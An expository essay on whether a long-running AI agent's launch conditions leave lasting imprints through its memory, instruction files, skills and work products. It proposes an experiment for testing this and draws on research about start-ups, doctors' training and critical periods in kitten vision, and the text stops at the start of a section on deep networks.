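# How early deployment conditions imprint lasting behavior on long-running agent systems

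## What a long-running agent carries forward, and what would count as an imprint

A long-running agent is a language model that works through many tasks or sessions with tools and keeps stored state between them, such as instructions, notes, saved procedures and unfinished work. Unlike a chatbot without memory, which starts every conversation from the same state, it starts each session from the state left by earlier ones. Somebody sets it up once with instructions, permissions and a first run of tasks (its launch conditions), and may then leave it working for months.

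Biologists have long asked whether early experience can affect an animal after the experience ends, and sociologists have asked the same about young companies. Both call such a lasting effect an imprint. Whether agents form imprints matters to the people who oversee them. If agents do, carelessness in the first week does more harm than the same carelessness in the twentieth, and overseers should examine the early period most closely. Otherwise, an early mistake is different from a later one only in having had more time to do damage.

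### Model, harness and stored state

The model at the center of an agent is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights in training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each time the model runs, it takes in text, called the context, and produces more text. It retains nothing after the run ends.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and carries out the actions the model requests. When the model's output contains a request to open a file or send an email, the harness does so and adds the result to the context. Stored state is everything outside the weights that persists between tasks. The harness copies part of it into the context at the start of a session, and the model may look up more as it works. An agent can remember earlier tasks only in these two ways.

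Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The action a at step t comes from the model π, given an input x, the current goals g, and what the reading function R fetches from the memory M. The function U then updates the memory using the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. M carries a time index but π does not, so if the weights are fixed, all lasting change inside the agent is in M. Actions determine what enters the memory and the memory shapes later actions, which is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes memory as an external repository that bridges frozen weights and a changing environment. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread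 over several sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers swapped an agent with active memory for one that had only a long context.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for an always-on agent: it keeps one identity across restarts, it owns durable records that it can alter, and it can use those records in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day can meet all three, so running around the clock is not essential. Nor is it sufficient, since an agent that runs continuously may still wipe its records between requests. Records that the agent never reads back don't affect its later actions, however many it keeps.

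Several companies released agents of this kind in 2026. In April, OpenAI introduced agents that a whole team shares, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says that they improve as teams guide and correct them. Google announced Gemini Spark in May. It runs the Gemini 3.5 model in a harness named Antigravity on dedicated cloud machines, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). By late July it was rolling out to Australian subscribers, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertised that it keeps working while the laptop is closed. The software blogger Willison (2026) called it a competitor to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its self-description in text files. Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, agents that each have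 their own cloud computer. Dots learn their owners' preferences from feedback, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic offers developers the same components under the name Claude Managed Agents. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten credits the memory feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors.

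### One instruction, from session 1 to session 50

The loop is easy to follow in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the agent keeps its notes in plain text. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives the example of a user who tells the agent to "always use pnpm, not npm." Both programs install the software libraries a project needs.

In session 1 the owner types that sentence, and the agent adds a line about pnpm to its project notes. Session 2 starts with an empty context, into which the harness loads the owner's instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of the agent's index of notes, including the line about pnpm. In session 50 the owner asks for a charting library without mentioning installers. The line is in the context again, and the agent runs pnpm where it might otherwise have run npm, although the model's weights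 have not changed since session 1.

What happens in one session may not affect later ones, for several reasons. The agent saves only what it judges useful for a later session, so it saves nothing from some sessions. A line below the 200-line mark, or in a separate topic file, stays out of the context until the agent opens the file. Even when a line is in the context, Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will comply with it, and where two rules conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. A user who needs certainty has to put the rule into the harness, which can block a command regardless of what the model decides.

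Meanwhile, the instruction has affected other files in the project. Suppose the agent has written a build script that calls pnpm, and pnpm has created a lock file (a list of exact library versions) in the project folder. The owner then changes her mind and deletes the line from the notes. In the next session, the agent finds the script and the lock file and reasonably keeps using pnpm, so the owner sees no change from deleting the line.

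### Where the past is kept, and who can change it

The note, the script and the lock file all carry the past forward, and an agent has other carriers too. They differ a good deal in who can change them.

| Carrier | What it holds | Who can change it | How easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | General abilities and tendencies from training | The developer; an owner can only switch models | Takes a training run or a new model |
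| Instruction files | Rules and background, mostly from people | Owner, team, administrators; the agent if someone asks it to | A text edit |
| Memory | The agent's notes on tasks, corrections and preferences | The agent as it works; people with access to the store | Easy for one entry, harder once other records repeat it |
| Skills | Saved procedures, often runnable code | The agent and its owner | Easy to delete, harder to check |
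| Work products | Code, documents, sent messages, purchases | Anyone with access, if the thing is still within reach | From a quick edit to impossible |
| Users' habits | What people have learned to ask for, approve and ignore | The users themselves | Slowly, and no file records them |

Several people can write an agent's instruction files, and some have more control than others. In Claude Code, an administrator can install an organization-wide file that individual users cannot exclude, while a project's file is shared with every teammate along with the code. Ding and colleagues also count permissions and credentials as stored state, along with lists of open commitments and the triggers that wake an agent. They point out that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end.

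Some products make it fairly easy to roll back part of an agent's memory to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, Managed Agents saves a copy of the new version each time a memory changes, and a developer can undo a change by fetching the older text and writing it back. The system always keeps recent copies but may delete others after 30 days, so if a fault in a frequently edited file goes unnoticed for six weeks, there may be no clean copy left. A developer can also attach a memory store as read-only, which prevents the agent from writing to it, but the default is read and write.

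Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded offered some form of rollback. They accept that overwriting a wrong preference is good enough where agent state is short-lived and disposable, but not where it lasts and has consequences. Overwriting and deleting also miss copies. In many memory systems, deleting a record leaves its content in the summaries the system made from it.

Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Du discusses, stores each verified routine as runnable JavaScript and combines these routines in new tasks. Anyone can delete a routine, but it is harder to know whether to delete it, because a routine the agent learned from one success may run months later in a situation it does not fit.

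Resetting an agent has the least effect on its work products and the people around it. Riley describes an early tester of Dots who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. Once such an invoice has been sent, rolling back the agent can't recall it. An owner who has approved forty good invoices may well stop reading them, and that habit would persist even if the agent were completely replaced.

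### An imprint and its neighbors

The terms for lasting effects come from several fields, and people use them loosely. The example of a dog running across a newly poured concrete path is enough to distinguish them.

An *imprint* is a trait acquired in a short receptive period that persists after the conditions that produced it have changed, like a paw print left in wet concrete. A *sensitive period* is a stretch of time in which an experience has a larger lasting effect than it would have later. A dog leaves a deep print ten minutes after the concrete is poured and a faint one after three hours. A *critical period* is a sensitive period after which ordinary experience can no longer produce or repair the effect. By the next day the concrete has hardened, so a dog leaves no new prints and a trowel can't smooth out the old one.

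*Path dependence* means that the outcome depends on the order and content of earlier events, often because early leads reinforce themselves. For example, the householder hides the print under a flowerpot, visitors walk around the pot and wear a track in the lawn, and next year's paving follows the track. *Lock-in* is a state in which changing course is so difficult or expensive that the current course persists even when people know a better one. The householder can see that the paving should have run along the fence, but moving it would mean digging up two paths, so the householder leaves it where it is.

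The *correction window* is the time during which overseers can undo a given fault at a cost they would accept. A householder who will pay only for a trowel has an afternoon to remove the paw print, while one who will pay to hire a grinder has much longer. The window therefore depends on the overseer's budget as well as on how quickly the concrete sets.

The same context has the same effect on a model with fixed weights in session 500 as in session 1. An owner who wiped all the stored state and gave the agent a clean workspace would get back the agent as it was at launch, but would lose everything useful it had picked up since. If such agents have sensitive periods, these must come from the way records, products and habits build up around the model.

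### Other reasons why a behavior lasts

Suppose an agent in its tenth week still does what it did in its first. Often this is because somebody wrote an instruction file at launch and nobody has changed it since, so the same instruction still causes the behavior in every session. If the owner removes the instruction and the behavior stops, there was no imprint.

A record can also outlast the circumstances it describes. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, about ChatGPT's memory system, a user mentions being in Singapore, flies home, later asks for take-out that is still open, and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The behavior persists after the conditions have changed, which meets half of the definition of an imprint. But the example doesn't show that early conditions had a special effect, since a record from last week would have misled the model just as well as one from the first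 day. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because it can still look relevant to the request. OpenAI's remedy is a background process that rewrites memories as time passes, so that an upcoming trip becomes a past one.

In an early-exposure effect, the same experience has more lasting influence on an agent because it came early. Persistence alone doesn't establish this, since behavior can also persist because of an unchanged instruction or a stale record. Editing the instruction or updating the record fixes those problems whenever someone finds them, so only an early-exposure effect gives a reason to concentrate on the first sessions.

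Early material could plausibly gain an advantage in several ways. A memory store in Managed Agents holds at most 2,000 memories. When it is full, new memories can't be added, but the old ones remain readable. Claude Code has a setup command that drafts a project's first instruction file, partly from rule files left by other coding tools. If an instruction file already exists, the command suggests improvements instead of overwriting it. Ding and colleagues observe that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence if it matches the agent's search more strongly. Luo and colleagues add that agents strongly tend to follow trajectories that succeeded before, so an early success could lead to more trajectories like it.

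Compression, by contrast, tends to weaken the influence of early experience. When a history outgrows the context, many harnesses replace older parts with summaries, then summarize the summaries. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 user interactions a day and is told on day one never to call the production database directly. Within a week, that instruction has been summarized at least three times, and a rare detail like this tends to vanish by the third. An instruction from yesterday has been summarized fewer times, or not at all. So an agent's earliest experience could have more or less influence than its later experience, depending on the harness, and only an experiment can show which.

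### The crossed test

The experiment starts two agents with the same model, harness and empty stores. It needs an exposure that can come early or late, such as ten sessions with a hurried owner who accepts code without tests, after which a careful owner takes over permanently. The outcome is the share of later tasks in which the agent skips the tests.

| Agent | Before the exposure | Hurried owner | After the exposure | Measurement |
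|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing | Sessions 1–10 | 40 ordinary sessions (11–50) | After session 50 |
| Late | 40 ordinary sessions (1–40) | Sessions 41–50 | The same 40 tasks (51–90) | After session 90 |

Both agents have the same amount of experience after the exposure, so its effects have had the same time to fade. If both were measured after session 50 instead, the late agent would come straight from its hurried owner, and any early effect would be compared with a fresh one. The longer schedule does make the late agent older when measured. No design can avoid this, because age at measurement is age at exposure plus the time since. The experimenter therefore adds control agents that work for the careful owner throughout, and measures them after 50 and after 90 sessions.

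Write B(s, d) for the rate of skipped tests in an agent that met the hurried owner after s sessions and took the measurement d sessions after that owner left, and C(t) for the rate in a control agent after t sessions. The effect of the exposure is

E(s, d) = B(s, d) − C(s + 10 + d)

and an early-exposure effect means that E(0, 40) is larger than E(40, 40). If the early agent skips tests in 30% of tasks and its control in 10%, while the late agent skips them in 17% and its control in 7%, the effects are 20 and 10 points, and the early exposure has counted double. Two equal effects above zero would mean that the experience lasts but its timing does not matter, as with the Singapore record. A larger effect in the late agent would point to a harness that favors recent material. Since the same model can give different answers to the same request, each of these rates has to come from many runs.

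The next step is to find which part of the agent carries the difference. This is easier with agents than with animals or companies, because an experimenter can copy an agent with its entire stored state. She makes four copies of each agent and changes one thing in each copy: she restores the launch version of the instruction files in the first, empties the memory in the second, removes the skills from the third, and swaps the project folder for a clean one in the fourth. If emptying the memory closes the gap between early and late, then the memory was carrying the difference.

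Resetting one carrier at a time can mislead when two carriers hold the same thing. In the pnpm example, deleting the note left the lock file in place, and deleting the lock file would have left the note, so either reset alone would have made the deleted carrier seem to have no effect. The experimenter can instead reset carriers in pairs, or transplant one carrier into a fresh agent to see whether the behavior appears there. If the weights are unchanged, resetting every carrier at once must remove the effect. If any of it remains, she has overlooked a carrier, most likely the user. She cannot copy the user, so she can test the user's habits only by giving the old agent to a new user or a new agent to the old user.

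## Start-ups and doctors: how founding conditions last and fade

An experimenter can copy an agent and assign a hurried owner to one copy early and to the other late. Companies can't be copied, so sociologists have instead compared organizations that started differently and asked how much of the difference remained years later.

### Industries that kept the shape of their era

In a 1965 handbook chapter, *Social Structure and Organizations*, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in the same era stay alike long after that era ends. Builders in his day still relied on skilled crafts, craft unions and specialized subcontractors, much as European cities had organized building before the industrial revolution. Industries that arose with the railroads or later employed more clerks.

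Stinchcombe offered three explanations for why old organizational forms persist. The form may still be the best one for the work, habit, vested interests and a supporting ideology may protect it, or the organization may face no rival good enough to force a change. If craft labor is the best way to put up a building, a construction firm founded tomorrow would choose it too, and the resemblance wouldn't be evidence that founding conditions have lasting effects. Similarity among organizations founded in the same era is therefore a reason to look for imprints, but it doesn't establish them.

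*Imprinting* (2013), by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, reviews the research that followed. It defines imprinting as a process in which an organization is unusually open to influence for a brief period, during that period takes on features that reflect its surroundings, and keeps those features even when the surroundings change a good deal.

They distinguish imprinting from path dependence, which can start with a small accident and needs no receptive period. If a firm founded in a credit crunch stayed frugal through ten years of easy money, that would be an imprint, because its frugality reflects the conditions of its founding. A firm that picks a supplier by coin toss and then builds every machine around that supplier's parts is path dependent. Many real cases involve both imprinting and path dependence.

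### How the Stanford researchers classified founders

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began visiting young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that eligible firms had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old. The researchers approached 376 firms, some of which had already closed or moved away, and 173 took part. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

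Interviewers asked the founders if they had started with a blueprint for organizing the company, and asked the current chief executives if they had one now. Two researchers independently coded each answer on three dimensions: what would keep employees at the firm, what the firm looked for in hiring, and how it would control the work. The answers clustered in a few of the 36 possible combinations, and the team named five blueprints. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports how many of 156 firms still had the founder's type of blueprint at the time of the interviews.

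| Blueprint | What keeps employees | What the firm hires for | What controls the work | Founders | Same type at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | Cultural fit | Peers | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
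| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The boss's direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Other combinations | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

The coding can exaggerate persistence. When a respondent would not rank one option above the others, the researchers used a default, and the defaults together made up the engineering blueprint. If the founder and the chief executive both gave vague answers, the firm would therefore be coded as an engineering firm that had never changed.

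The founder's blueprint was nonetheless visible in the firm years later. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, found that it helped predict which personnel policies a firm adopted and when, and how soon it hired its first full-time human resources manager. The team's 1999 paper looked at administrative intensity, roughly the share of a firm's workforce in management and administration. By Baron and colleagues' account, a firm's present administrative intensity was strongly related to the founder's blueprint but unrelated to the current chief executive's. AcaWiki's summary of the 1999 paper, *Building the iron cage*, also reports a link to the first year's staff: a firm with 25% more women that year would have only about 80% as much management.

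The comparison between founder and chief executive addresses the concern that founders revised their recollections to fit the company as it now was. If they had, their accounts should have matched the present company no better than the chief executives' did, but they matched it better. This is also the closest this research comes to directly comparing early and late influence, and the early influence was stronger. But the comparison favored founders, because their blueprints had shaped hiring since the first day, while a chief executive who arrived last year had barely had time to add or remove a layer of managers. The crossed test avoids this imbalance.

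### What it cost to change the blueprint

Baron and colleagues had usable figures on staff turnover from 101 firms, covering 327 firm-years between 1991 and 1995. On average about 13% of employees left in a year. The researchers counted how many of the three dimensions differed between the founder's blueprint and the chief executive's, and fitted the square root of annual turnover (in percent) to that count:

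√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × dimensions changed

Squaring the right-hand side gives about 7% a year for a firm that changed nothing and about 21% for one that changed all three dimensions. The paper's figure of 3.92 points for the difference comes from squaring 3 × 0.660 without the constant. The coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.644, with controls for the founder's blueprint and for the firm's size, age, industry, financing and changes of chief executive.

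The employees who left seem to have been mostly long-serving ones. With recent turnover held constant, each changed dimension was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share of staff who had been there six months or less, and a fall of 4.6 points in the share who had been there five years or more. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that a blueprint is maintained partly by the people who learned it, and that they leave when the firm abandons it.

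Start-ups that replaced their chief executive had higher turnover, but accounting for changes in the blueprint reduced the difference by more than half, and what remained was not statistically significant.

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, vanished, or sold itself in what the business press described as a failure. Firms that had changed the blueprint failed at roughly three times the rate of comparable firms that had neither changed it nor hired an outside chief executive, whether or not they had also hired an outsider. Hiring an outsider while keeping the blueprint made no appreciable difference to the failure rate. Among the 42 firms that went public during the follow-up, market value grew about 5% more slowly per month at those that had changed the blueprint without hiring an outside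 chief executive. This combination had no significant effect on whether a firm went public.

The failure study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the turnover study. In the turnover study, the researchers could not date the changes, so some firms may have rewritten their blueprints because people were already leaving. In the failure study, they recorded the changes before the failures happened. Hidden trouble could still have led a firm to change its blueprint and later to fail, without the change causing the failure. Hannan and colleagues looked for such warning signs and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change, all of which they had controlled for. That is reassuring, but 28 failures are too few to support many fine distinctions.

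Turnover also depended on which blueprint a firm left and which it adopted. It was especially high when firms dropped the star or commitment blueprint for an irregular mixture, while moves from engineering to bureaucracy were less disruptive. One firm that changed from bureaucracy to engineering had lower turnover than firms that kept their original blueprint, presumably because engineers preferred the new arrangement. Several of these comparisons rest on only one or two firms.

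These results are closer to lock-in than to a critical period in the strict sense, because firms could still leave the founder's plan, though doing so harmed them. In the failure study, 75 of 156 firms had changed their blueprint in some respect. The data also don't show a window for correction closing. The changes are undated, so nobody can say whether one made in year two did less harm than one made in year eight, but Hannan and colleagues found that the effect of a changed blueprint did not vary significantly with the firm's age.

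### Why a founding arrangement persists

Founding conditions last partly because of inertia. Organizations tend to keep their central features because changing them unsettles everything that depends on them. Hannan and colleagues repeat Michael Hannan and John Freeman's 1984 example of a university, which changes its textbooks constantly but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training, because the curriculum is the basis for how money and posts are shared out. Employees also come to regard the original terms as a promise. The loss in market growth was somewhat larger when existing leaders changed the blueprint than when an outsider did, which Hannan and colleagues interpret as staff and investors reacting to a breach of trust.

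Newcomers keep the arrangement going after its inventors have left. One founder interviewed by the Stanford team wrote an employee handbook in the company's first year, as her first task as chief executive, and still knew exactly where it was in her filing cabinet. Someone who joins in year five reads the handbook and copies nearby colleagues, and a year later is an example for newer employees. Those who dislike the arrangement tend to leave. High enough turnover can interrupt this process. Baron and colleagues calculate that a firm with 13% annual turnover still has 43% of a starting group after six years, while a firm with 26% turnover has only 16%.

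Some practices are also complementary, meaning they work better together than apart. A start-up that spends heavily on training gains more from careful hiring and from policies that keep people, because employees it trains might otherwise leave for competitors. Baron and colleagues cite a study of steel production lines in which a new personnel practice raised productivity more when related practices were already in place or were introduced at the same time. A manager who replaces one practice and keeps the rest may therefore see performance fall and wrongly conclude that the old practice was better. She would have to change several at once to find out. An owner who deletes an agent's note but leaves the build script and the lock file has a similar problem, although those files duplicate one another rather than supporting one another as a firm's practices do.

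Baron and his coauthors add a psychological reason for such bundles. People find it hard to hold contradictory principles, and employees learn a simple, consistent message more easily. A company that tells its employees they are a family, for example, will find it awkward to treat them as interchangeable.

### How doctors lose the habits of their training

The start-up data provide little evidence of how fast an imprint fades. Studies of individuals, who Marquis and Tilcsik say can also carry imprints, are more helpful here. American doctors finish their education with a residency, several years of supervised work in a hospital, and the regions where they train differ greatly in how much they spend on patients. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training*, a 2014 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Candice Chen and colleagues studied whether doctors keep those spending habits after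 training.

The researchers used 2011 claims from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The sample included 2,851 doctors in family and internal medicine who had completed residency between 1992 and 2010 and who cared for nearly 492,000 Medicare patients. The researchers grouped both the training regions and the current practice regions into low, average and high spending, so they could compare doctors who worked in regions with similar spending but had trained in regions with different spending.

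Doctors who trained in high-spending regions cost Medicare more per patient per year than doctors who trained in low-spending regions. The gap was $1,926 among doctors practicing in high-spending regions and $897 among those in average regions. In low-spending regions it was $533 and not statistically significant. After adjusting for patient, community and doctor characteristics, Chen and colleagues estimated the overall gap at 7%, or about $522.

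The gap was smaller among doctors who had been out of residency longer. It was 29%, or $2,434, among those one to seven years out, but the researchers found no significant difference among those 16 to 19 years out. The habits doctors learned in training outlasted a move to a new employer and new patients, then seem to have faded over a decade or two of ordinary practice without deliberate correction.

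The decline may not mean that habits fade, because Chen and colleagues compared different doctors in a single year instead of following the same doctors over time. The most experienced group had trained in the 1990s. If residencies in high- and low-spending regions taught more similar habits then, the older doctors would show a smaller gap even if nobody's habits had faded. Doctors also have some choice about where they train, and those who already prefer to order many tests might choose particular hospitals.

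In the notation of the crossed test, the study estimates something like E(0, d), the effect of an exposure at the start of a career measured after increasing delays d. A more basic limit is that it has no matching group of doctors who spent three years in a high-spending region in mid-career and then moved away. If their habits had lasted just as long, residency would be an influential experience without being a sensitive period. The study therefore provides good evidence that the effect persists and fades, but no evidence that this depends on the exposure coming early in a career.

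### Survivors, and founders who never left

Studies of companies have the further problem that failed companies can't be surveyed. Baron and colleagues complained in 1996 that most research on employment systems looked either at single cases or at organizations that had already survived a long time. Suppose that 100 start-ups open and half of them change their blueprint, and that 30% of those fail, compared with 10% of the rest. A researcher who arrives afterward finds 45 firms that kept their blueprint and 35 that changed it. The researcher would conclude that 56% of firms keep their blueprint, when only half of the original 100 did. The more a change of blueprint raises the risk of failure, the more a sample of survivors understates how often firms change.

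The Stanford project reduced this bias by finding firms when they were young, but it could not include a start-up that failed in its second year with eight employees. Hannan and colleagues counted failures only from the time each firm entered the sample. NASDAQ had also delisted seven of the firms in their analysis of market value. Dropping those firms would have left only the healthier ones, so the researchers estimated each firm's risk of delisting and included it in the model.

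Founders who stay also make it hard to tell whether imprinting explains the persistence. Of the firms that supplied turnover data, 44% still had a founder as chief executive, and 57% of those had kept every dimension of the blueprint, compared with 23% of the firms run by someone else. Much of the persistence therefore looks like a founder continuing to want what she wanted at the start, and the same founder may well have answered both interview questions. The 23% that kept the blueprint under a non-founder provide the most direct evidence of imprinting, along with the finding on administrative intensity. But those firms are hard to interpret too, because a board that likes the founder's plan can hire a successor who shares it.

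Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession*, describe earlier findings on whether succession harms or helps organizations as inconclusive. They propose that the effect of a founder's departure depends on circumstances such as the founder's ideological zeal and the managerial roles the founder had filled. The departure would be more disruptive if the founder had personally held the organization together than if they had written down how it worked.

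### Later layers

Marquis and Tilcsik argue that organizations can become open to influence again after founding, during major transitions. Going public may be one such transition. Founders and executives told the Stanford team that it required people with new skills, such as financial reporting, and could leave staff without a goal. One chief executive had worried for some time about what would motivate employees once they could sell their shares. Turnover was lower the longer a firm had been public. That would fit a period of upheaval followed by settling down, but the researchers thought stock options that employees could not yet exercise might also explain it.

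If there are several such periods, an organization can carry several imprints, with older ones persisting beneath newer ones. *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, an article in Organization Science, calls these "sedimented imprints," after the way rock forms in layers. This may have happened at the 12 Stanford firms that began on engineering lines and had a bureaucratic chief executive by the time of the interview. Colleagues can keep an old habit of settling things among themselves after new procedures are introduced, and a visitor who reads only the procedures will miss the habit.

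A skill learned under founding conditions can also acquire a new use. Marquis and Zhi Huang studied American banks in *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010). Some banks were founded where the law let them open branches, so they had to learn early how to run scattered offices. Decades later, deregulation allowed banks to buy others across state lines, and that skill suited acquisitions, a task that did not exist when the banks were founded.

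Alexy, Poetz and colleagues (2021) note a view among scholars that founders' beliefs about how to organize work restrict later changes. They give the example of GitHub, where employees chose their own tasks and had no bosses for the first seven years. GitHub gave up that arrangement in the mid-2010s, so the founders' design lasted a long time for a start-up but was not permanent.

### The prediction for agents

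Research on organizations suggests that the traits a long-running agent acquires at launch will outlast changes of task, user and model. An experimenter could test this by taking the early agents and their controls from the crossed test and deleting the launch instructions, since leaving those in place would be like studying a company whose founder still runs it. She would then give every agent the same ordinary work before changing one thing for each group. Some agents would move from programming to invoices, others would get a new user, and the rest would get a new language model but keep their stored state.

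If launch conditions leave an imprint, the two groups should still differ after each of these changes. The start-up evidence suggests that replacing the model may matter less than expected, since a new chief executive made little difference to whether a start-up failed if the blueprint stayed the same. The comparison is loose, because a language model's training influences every decision the agent makes, while a chief executive does only part of a company's work. The study of doctors suggests that any difference will shrink, so she should measure it after 10, 50 and 200 sessions. She also needs the late agents for comparison, which the study of doctors lacks. And she has to keep counting agents that their owners abandon, because those whose launches went badly are the most likely to be missing at session 200.

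## Kittens and neural networks: learning windows that close, and ways they reopen

The study of American doctors had no comparison group that met the same conditions in mid-career, but experiments on animal vision have compared young animals with adults. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began closing one eye in kittens and in adult cats. They were motivated partly by a puzzle about cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Children born with a cataract often see poorly for life even after a surgeon removes it, while adults who have had cataracts for years see normally after surgery.

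### One closed eye, early and late

In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) described kittens that spent their first three months with the lids of one eye stitched shut, which let through some light but no shapes. After the eye was opened, the kittens were blind in it. The fault appeared to lie in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first processes signals from the eyes, where most cells now responded only to the eye that had stayed open.

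Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, varied the age at which one eye was closed and how long it stayed closed. Kittens became susceptible quite suddenly near the start of their fourth week, stayed highly susceptible until sometime between the sixth and eighth weeks, and stopped being susceptible around the end of the third month. Three months of closure from birth cut the share of cells that the eye could influence from 85% to about 7%. At the peak of the sensitive period, six days of closure had a similar effect. In an adult cat, more than a year of closure had no detectable effect.

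The crossed test's requirement of equal delays hardly matters here, because the late exposure had no effect even at the start, and the effect of the early exposure was still clear up to five years after the researchers reopened the eye.

Wiesel and Hubel first looked for recovery in *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens*, which followed seven kittens for 3 to 18 months after three months of eye closure. In four of them, they closed the good eye when they opened the other, to force the kitten to use the newly opened one. These kittens did as badly as the rest. One, which had led a group of about a dozen animals, became meek and anxious and remained so after 18 months. In another, 45 of the 54 cells recorded still responded only to the eye that had been open at first.

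Either the lost connections could not grow back, or the animals were by then too old. Wiesel and Hubel saw that these explanations were hard to separate in kittens, because producing the damage took up most of the period when the brain was still flexible. Later experiments that swapped the closed and open eyes of monkeys at different ages gave a clearer answer. After a swap at three weeks, nearly all cells switched to the eye that had been closed first. After a swap at six weeks, the cells also switched, but that eye's incoming nerve fibers regained only their normal territory. A swap at one year had no effect.

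At one year, however, closing an eye for the first time could still shift a monkey's cells moderately toward the open eye. The period when damage could be repaired therefore ended before the period when it could be caused. Wiesel illustrated each age with a single monkey, so the ages are approximate, but he concluded that connections are harder to repair once they have changed. An overseer who assumed that a system could be corrected for as long as new experience still affected it easily would, in this case, have waited too long.

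The damage came mainly from competition between the eyes, not from disuse. In monkeys that had both eyes closed for their first four weeks, cells still responded briskly to one eye or the other, although few responded to both. R. W. Guillery tested this in kittens with one closed eye by destroying a small patch of the retina in the open eye. The relay cells serving the closed eye were normal in size where they faced no competition from the open eye, and shrunken elsewhere. The loss was so hard to reverse because connections from the open eye had taken over the space.

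### What closes the window in a brain, and what has reopened it

*A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) discusses two changes that make early wiring permanent. With visual experience, the connections that carry signals into the cortex gradually lose a type of receptor they need to change. Inhibitory cells, which restrain their neighbors' firing, also mature and consolidate the circuits that experience has built. *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil* also describes perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules around nerve cells, as a structural barrier.

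Gorzek and Trachtenberg, though, doubt that the window opens later than the eyes do. Hubel and Wiesel's kittens seemed unaffected by eye closure in the first days after their eyes opened because the researchers measured the balance between the eyes. Closing the stronger eye in that week keeps the weaker one from developing normally, even though the weaker one can see. The closed eye's responses still mature fairly normally, so it dominates, as the stronger eye does in any animal of that age, and the balance looks normal. If this is right, vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and researchers using the standard measure missed this for half a century.

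Researchers have since found several ways to restore flexibility in adult animals:

- Transplanting immature inhibitory cells into the cortex of adult mice starts a new critical period about 34 days later, when the cells reach the age at which an ordinary one occurs.
- Deleting a receptor called NgR1 from one layer of the cortex keeps adult mice as flexible as juveniles.
- Keeping animals in darkness for a time also works, in mice as old as 535 days according to *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults*.

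Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) reported the most direct repair in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*. Amblyopia is poor vision that results from an early imbalance between the eyes. The usual treatment, patching the good eye, does little for most patients who start after age ten. Fong and colleagues closed one eye in young mice for three weeks, until after the critical period had ended, then injected the good eye once with a toxin that silences its nerve cells for a day or two. The weak eye's responses rose to normal and stayed there for weeks, and the good eye recovered fully as the toxin wore off. When they instead stitched the good eye shut for a week, the weak eye's gains soon disappeared. Silencing the good eye also led to lasting recovery in cats.

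A critical period, as defined earlier, ends when *ordinary* experience can no longer repair the effect. Injecting a nerve toxin is not ordinary experience, so the kittens' critical period was real even though the effect could still be corrected afterward. Patching and silencing both temporarily take the good eye out of use, but only silencing stops its signals completely. The connections could still change, but the treatment had to create the conditions for that change.

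### Blurred pictures first

Artificial neural networks have no inhibitory cells or perineuronal nets. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether they have critical periods anyway. They trained networks to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to clear pictures and trained for 160 more epochs. Every network saw the same number of clear pictures, however long it had trained on blurred ones.

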